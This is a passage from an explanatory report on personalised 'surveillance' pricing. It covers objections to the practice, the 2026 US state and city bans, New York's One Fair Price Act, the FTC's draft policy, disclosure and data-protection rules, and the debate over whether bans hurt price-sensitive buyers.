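Some buyers object to paying more than other people for the same thing. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) quotes George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, as saying that shoppers find it "viscerally offensive" when sellers assess how much they are willing to pay. Slover added that shoppers used to be essentially anonymous when shops set their prices.

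This objection is weaker if most buyers pay less, but those who pay more still have a complaint, which is stronger when their losses exceed everyone else's gains. At ZipRecruiter, most businesses would have gained from personalised prices compared with a single price of $327, but the minority would have lost much more in total. In a buyer-optimal segmentation nobody pays more than the uniform price, so buyers can complain only about how they share the gain.

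Secrecy is a separate objection. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argues that buyers cannot reasonably avoid a higher price if they do not know that a seller has personalised it. Telling buyers that prices are personalised would answer this objection, even if the prices stayed the same. Giving most people low prices would not, because buyers who cannot see other people's prices do not know whether their own is one of the low ones.

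The FTC also argues that sellers can provide the benefits of personalised prices without concealing them. This is probably true of a student discount but less clear for a discount based on a prediction, because buyers who know how the prediction works can change their behaviour to get a better price, as some of Porat's participants did. This makes the predictions worse, and the seller may then offer fewer discounts.

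Other objections concern the data itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, told New York City's council that data brokers exploit people's most sensitive information (EPIC, 2026). Consumer Reports objects to profiles that include search history and guesses about a person's family, health or income (*Memorandum in Support of A9349B and S8623B*, 2026). Someone whose illness a shop has inferred has the same complaint whether the shop then raises or lowers the price, so the objection doesn't depend on how many buyers pay less. But it applies just as much to targeted advertising.

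The last objection is that sellers may exploit urgent need. Paul, Weiss lists examples from the FTC, including a hotel that charges more to someone travelling to a funeral and a shop that charges a recent crime victim more for security cameras. New York City's council cited a whistleblower who alleged that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Discounts for other buyers don't help the person travelling to the funeral. The objection is strongest when buyers are willing to pay more because of hardship, and it hardly applies when they are willing to pay more because they are wealthy.

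A seller can also exploit buyers' need without any personal data. A hotel that raises all its prices after a flood charges more to people who have lost their homes. A ban on personalised prices would not stop that, although laws on emergency pricing might.

### Where bans apply

Several American states and cities passed bans in 2026, mostly on personalised prices for food. The table shows the five bans with the clearest terms, as of early December 2026.

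| Place | Status | Sellers covered | Discounts still allowed | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | In force since 1 October 2026 | Large food shops and food delivery services | Promotions, loyalty benefits, prices given in exchange for data | Fines of up to $10,000, or $25,000 for repeats |
| Connecticut | In force | Retailers and delivery services | Discounts, without a duty to publish the terms | State officials only |
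| New Jersey | Signed; starts 1 August 2027 | Sellers of groceries and some household goods | Openly offered discounts, loyalty benefits | State officials and lawsuits by buyers |
| New York State | Passed in June; awaiting the governor | Nearly all sellers to consumers | Disclosed discounts of certain kinds | Fines of up to $5,000, then $20,000 |
| New York City | Passed on 12 November; awaiting the mayor | Nearly all businesses | Genuine discounts, loyalty programmes | Fines of up to $1,000 |

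Maryland's ban covers food stores of at least 15,000 square feet and companies that deliver food for others. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), these businesses may not use personal data to set a higher price for food that is exempt from sales tax, which is most food bought to eat at home. Buyers cannot sue, and the state must give a seller 45 days to correct a violation before it takes action, so a seller that stops within that time pays no penalty.

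The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* also bars a food retailer or delivery service from using data on protected characteristics if the effect is to deny a person an advantage that others get. Its definition of such data includes information that identifies a protected trait "by implication". This could cover proxies such as a postcode, although the courts have yet to interpret it.

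Connecticut bans surveillance pricing by retail sellers and third-party delivery services, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm*. The start dates of two of the state's pricing bills have passed. One was 1 July 2026, according to Chain Store Age's *Connecticut governor signs bill to regulate surveillance pricing*, and the other was 1 October, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's official analysis (2026).

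New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act is the first state law to let buyers sue over surveillance pricing, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). It also bans new electronic shelf labels for a year. The law still lets shops charge more to cover certain differences in cost, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting 'Surveillance' Pricing for Groceries* (2026). Shoppers may find it hard to sue, because they see only their own price and cannot easily show that a seller used data to raise it.

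In October 2026, Seattle became the first American city to adopt a ban, according to Smalley. New York City's council passed its own by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November. In early December, *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker intro.nyc, still listed the bill as awaiting the mayor's signature. Mayor Zohran Mamdani had welcomed its passage. Under the city's charter, a bill becomes law without a signature after 30 days unless the mayor vetoes it.

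Not every governor agreed. Jared Polis of Colorado vetoed a similar bill in June 2026, according to The Jersey Vindicator.

### New York State's ban in detail

New York State's bill, the One Fair Price Act, is the broadest state measure because it covers almost every industry. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), and had not decided by 19 November. Smalley reports that supporters also fear she will sign it but weaken the wording. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law, so by late June 2027 if Hochul signs it by the deadline.

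A bill published by the New York State Senate defines surveillance pricing as using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same good. Personal data means anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular person or device. A taxi app may still use a passenger's location to work out the distance or local demand if the passenger knowingly shared it. The bill also exempts insurance and credit, where the price depends on the customer's risk.

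A seller could still give some customers lower prices based on data about them, in four main ways:

- It can offer discounts to members of a loyalty programme, including higher tiers for people who buy more.
- It can offer discounts to broad groups such as pensioners, teachers or veterans, if buyers say themselves that they belong.
- It can offer discounts based only on what the customer has bought from it before.
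- On an online marketplace, the platform can base discounts on a buyer's past purchases from the same merchant, and can offer a one-time discount to a merchant's new customers.

In each case, the seller must disclose the discount or the data behind it and give the same discount to everyone who meets the published conditions. The seller generally may not combine purchase history with other data.

These conditions would rule out most of the methods in earlier sections. If a model uses hundreds of features to pick each customer's coupon, the shop could not easily publish the conditions for getting one. A discount offered only to people who left a full cart without buying would also fail, because it depends on browsing data. A shop could still send those people an advertisement for a discount open to everyone.

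Under the bill, a marketplace platform could not combine a buyer's purchases from several merchants to predict how much that buyer would pay one of them. The bill would also forbid collecting or sharing personal data to make surveillance pricing possible, so a platform that sends merchants signals about buyers could break the law even if it sets no prices.

As a result, the ban would apply to schemes that help buyers as well as those that hurt them. The buyer-optimal segmentation and the fairer alternatives to it all use data about individuals to bring about different prices, so they would be illegal even if no buyer paid more than the uniform price.

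Some practices fall outside the ban. Random price tests do not use personal data, so the bill would probably not have stopped Instacart's. Price steering does not change any price, so it would stay legal. The bill also protects only people who buy for personal or household use, so ZipRecruiter could keep personalising its prices for businesses.

### High list prices and personalised discounts

Every ban in the table allows some discounts, which gives sellers a way round it. Maryland's law bans a *higher* price based on personal data but exempts promotional offers, so a food shop could raise its list price for everyone and use personal data to decide who gets a discount.

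In its statement on Connecticut's law, Consumer Reports makes a similar complaint. It asks the state to exempt only discounts with public terms, because otherwise businesses can secretly profile shoppers and offer them different prices. It also wants buyers to be able to sue.

New York State's bill requires sellers to calculate any personal discount from a reference price, which must be one they openly offered to the public for a substantial and recent period. This prevents a seller from inventing a reference price for one customer. But the bill does not require that many people paid the reference price, so a seller could still keep it high and give most customers a disclosed discount.

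### What sellers must disclose

A disclosure rule lets sellers personalise prices as long as they tell buyers. New York State has had one since July 2025, and the ban would replace it. The table compares it with three other rules.

| Rule | When a seller must give notice | What the notice includes |
|---|---|---|
| New York State, 2025 | An algorithm used the buyer's personal data to set the price | That fact, in a fixed sentence |
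| Connecticut | Personal data raised an online price | A statutory notice |
| FTC draft | The price is personalised and buyers would expect the same price for all | That fact, the basis for it and the types of data |
| European Union | Automated decision-making personalised the price | That fact |

New York requires the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". If a seller leaves it out, the attorney general sends a warning with a deadline, and can then ask a court to stop the seller. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* lists a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. Connecticut's notice rule applies to businesses that its ban does not cover. Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA* (2026) advises those businesses to separate price increases from discounts, since only the increases may need a notice.

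None of the notices has to include what other people paid. A buyer who reads New York's notice cannot tell whether the data raised or lowered the price. The notice could prompt buyers to compare prices elsewhere, which would help where rival sellers exist. It would be of little use to someone who needs a ride home and has only one app, and it does nothing about price gaps between groups.

The FTC published its draft policy on 19 August 2026 after a 2–0 vote. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*, the draft defines personalised pricing as using personal data to set prices based on how much the company thinks an individual will spend. This is close to setting prices from a prediction of how much a buyer values the product. The draft does not cover ordinary dynamic pricing, regional cost differences, insurance or credit.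 Crowell & Moring's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) adds that the duty to disclose covers personalised discounts, coupons and loyalty offers as well as prices, which makes it harder for a company to avoid disclosure by setting a high list price and personalising the discounts.

The commission has admitted that Congress has not given it the power to prohibit personalised pricing "in all circumstances", as quoted in InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026). It relies instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The comment period ran until late September 2026. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that even a final version would not have the force of law.

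According to the draft, little is known about how often companies use the practice. In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to charge some customers more. The FTC's 2025 findings came from firms that sell pricing tools, whereas these companies deal with shoppers directly, so their answers could show who paid more.

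Since May 2022, the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell consumers before they buy if the price was personalised using automated decision-making. The rule does not cover dynamic prices that depend only on market conditions, and sellers need not explain which data they used or whether the price went up.

### Limits on data

Data protection rules limit what sellers can know about buyers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis, such as consent, for any use of personal data, including to set prices. People can ask what data a company holds about them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, but lawyers disagree about whether setting an ordinary price has such an effect.

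China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires companies to make automated decisions transparently and fairly, and bars them from setting unreasonably different prices for different people. The price rule responds to a common complaint in China that platforms charge loyal customers more than new ones. A regulator has to decide which differences are unreasonable, so a company that gives new customers a discount cannot be sure the discount is legal. Serious violations can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

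According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Connecticut also now bans the sale of precise location data and requires data brokers to register with the state and delete people's records on request. These rules address the objection to the use of private data more directly than a ban on personalised prices does.

The effect of data limits on prices is hard to predict. At ZipRecruiter, some limits left buyers slightly worse off than they would have been with none. A rule that requires a seller to delete records can also confound its remaining data and lead it to charge everyone too much.

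Consent also has weaknesses. Maryland exempts a price that a shopper gets in exchange for personal data, so a shop could raise its ordinary price and offer the old one to people who agree to share. Shoppers who refused, to protect their privacy, would then pay more. Capping the price for anonymous buyers, as Liu and colleagues propose, would prevent this, but none of the American bans in the table has such a cap.

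### Do bans hurt price-sensitive buyers?

Business groups argue that bans take discounts away from the people who need them. In November 2026 the Business Council of New York State began a six-figure campaign against the state and city bills. The council claims that the state bill's wording would prevent certain discounts for specific customers (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). The Partnership for New York City argues in its *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* that companies would drop even legal offers for fear of a lawsuit, and that small firms would suffer most. The trade association NetChoice (2026) objects that different rules in each city would confuse sellers.

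The office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, which helped write the state bill, disputes the Business Council's reading. Both sides are partly right, because the bill permits the familiar discounts for pensioners, loyalty members and past customers but prohibits discounts based on browsing, inferred income or a model's prediction of how someone will respond. A shop could not legally use a model to find people on low incomes and offer them cheaper groceries, though it could offer a lower price to people who say they belong to a broad group.

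A ban on separate prices can hurt price-sensitive buyers and still help buyers as a whole. In the two-group example, suppose group B is pensioners, who pay 3, and group A is everyone else, who pay 5. If the law made the shop charge a single price, pensioners would lose, but the others would gain more.

New York's bill would not produce that result, because it permits a discount for pensioners. The shop could set a list price of 5 and give pensioners 2 off, with the same outcome as before. The exemption protects the pensioners business groups worry about, but it also lets the shop keep charging everyone else the higher price.

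If price-sensitive buyers would not buy at the uniform price, as in the market where buyers value the product at 1, 2, 5 and 6, banning discounts targeted at them would only do harm.

Opponents of bans can cite the ZipRecruiter study, in which personalised prices would have been lower than the best single price for most customers, and the Swedish survey, in which they would have let more people on low incomes get the vaccine. Both support the claim that personalised prices can help people buy things they would otherwise go without, but neither measures what groceries would cost a poor household under a ban.

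Supporters of bans can cite the same ZipRecruiter study, which estimated that buyers as a whole would lose a quarter of their surplus. According to Paul, Weiss, the FTC's draft also cites limited research suggesting that buyers are less likely to benefit as personalised pricing becomes more sophisticated. The ZipRecruiter study's example of six buyers shows that this is not always so.

NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing* (2026) cites an estimate of how much Instacart's price differences cost families. The estimate is weak evidence for the city's bill, because the Instacart price tests behind it apparently did not use personal data.

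A ban on personalised prices could also help buyers more in some markets than in others. In the Liftago simulation, it would return very little to passengers. It would help buyers more at a firm like ZipRecruiter, although a simple price cap would prevent most of the loss that a ban would.

No one has yet measured what any of the American bans did to prices. Maryland's ban was two months old in early December 2026. Its narrow scope may help economists, who could compare the prices of untaxed food in large shops with prices in smaller shops that the law does not cover, or in neighbouring states without a ban. They would need to record discounts too, since a shop could comply by personalising coupons instead of shelf prices.
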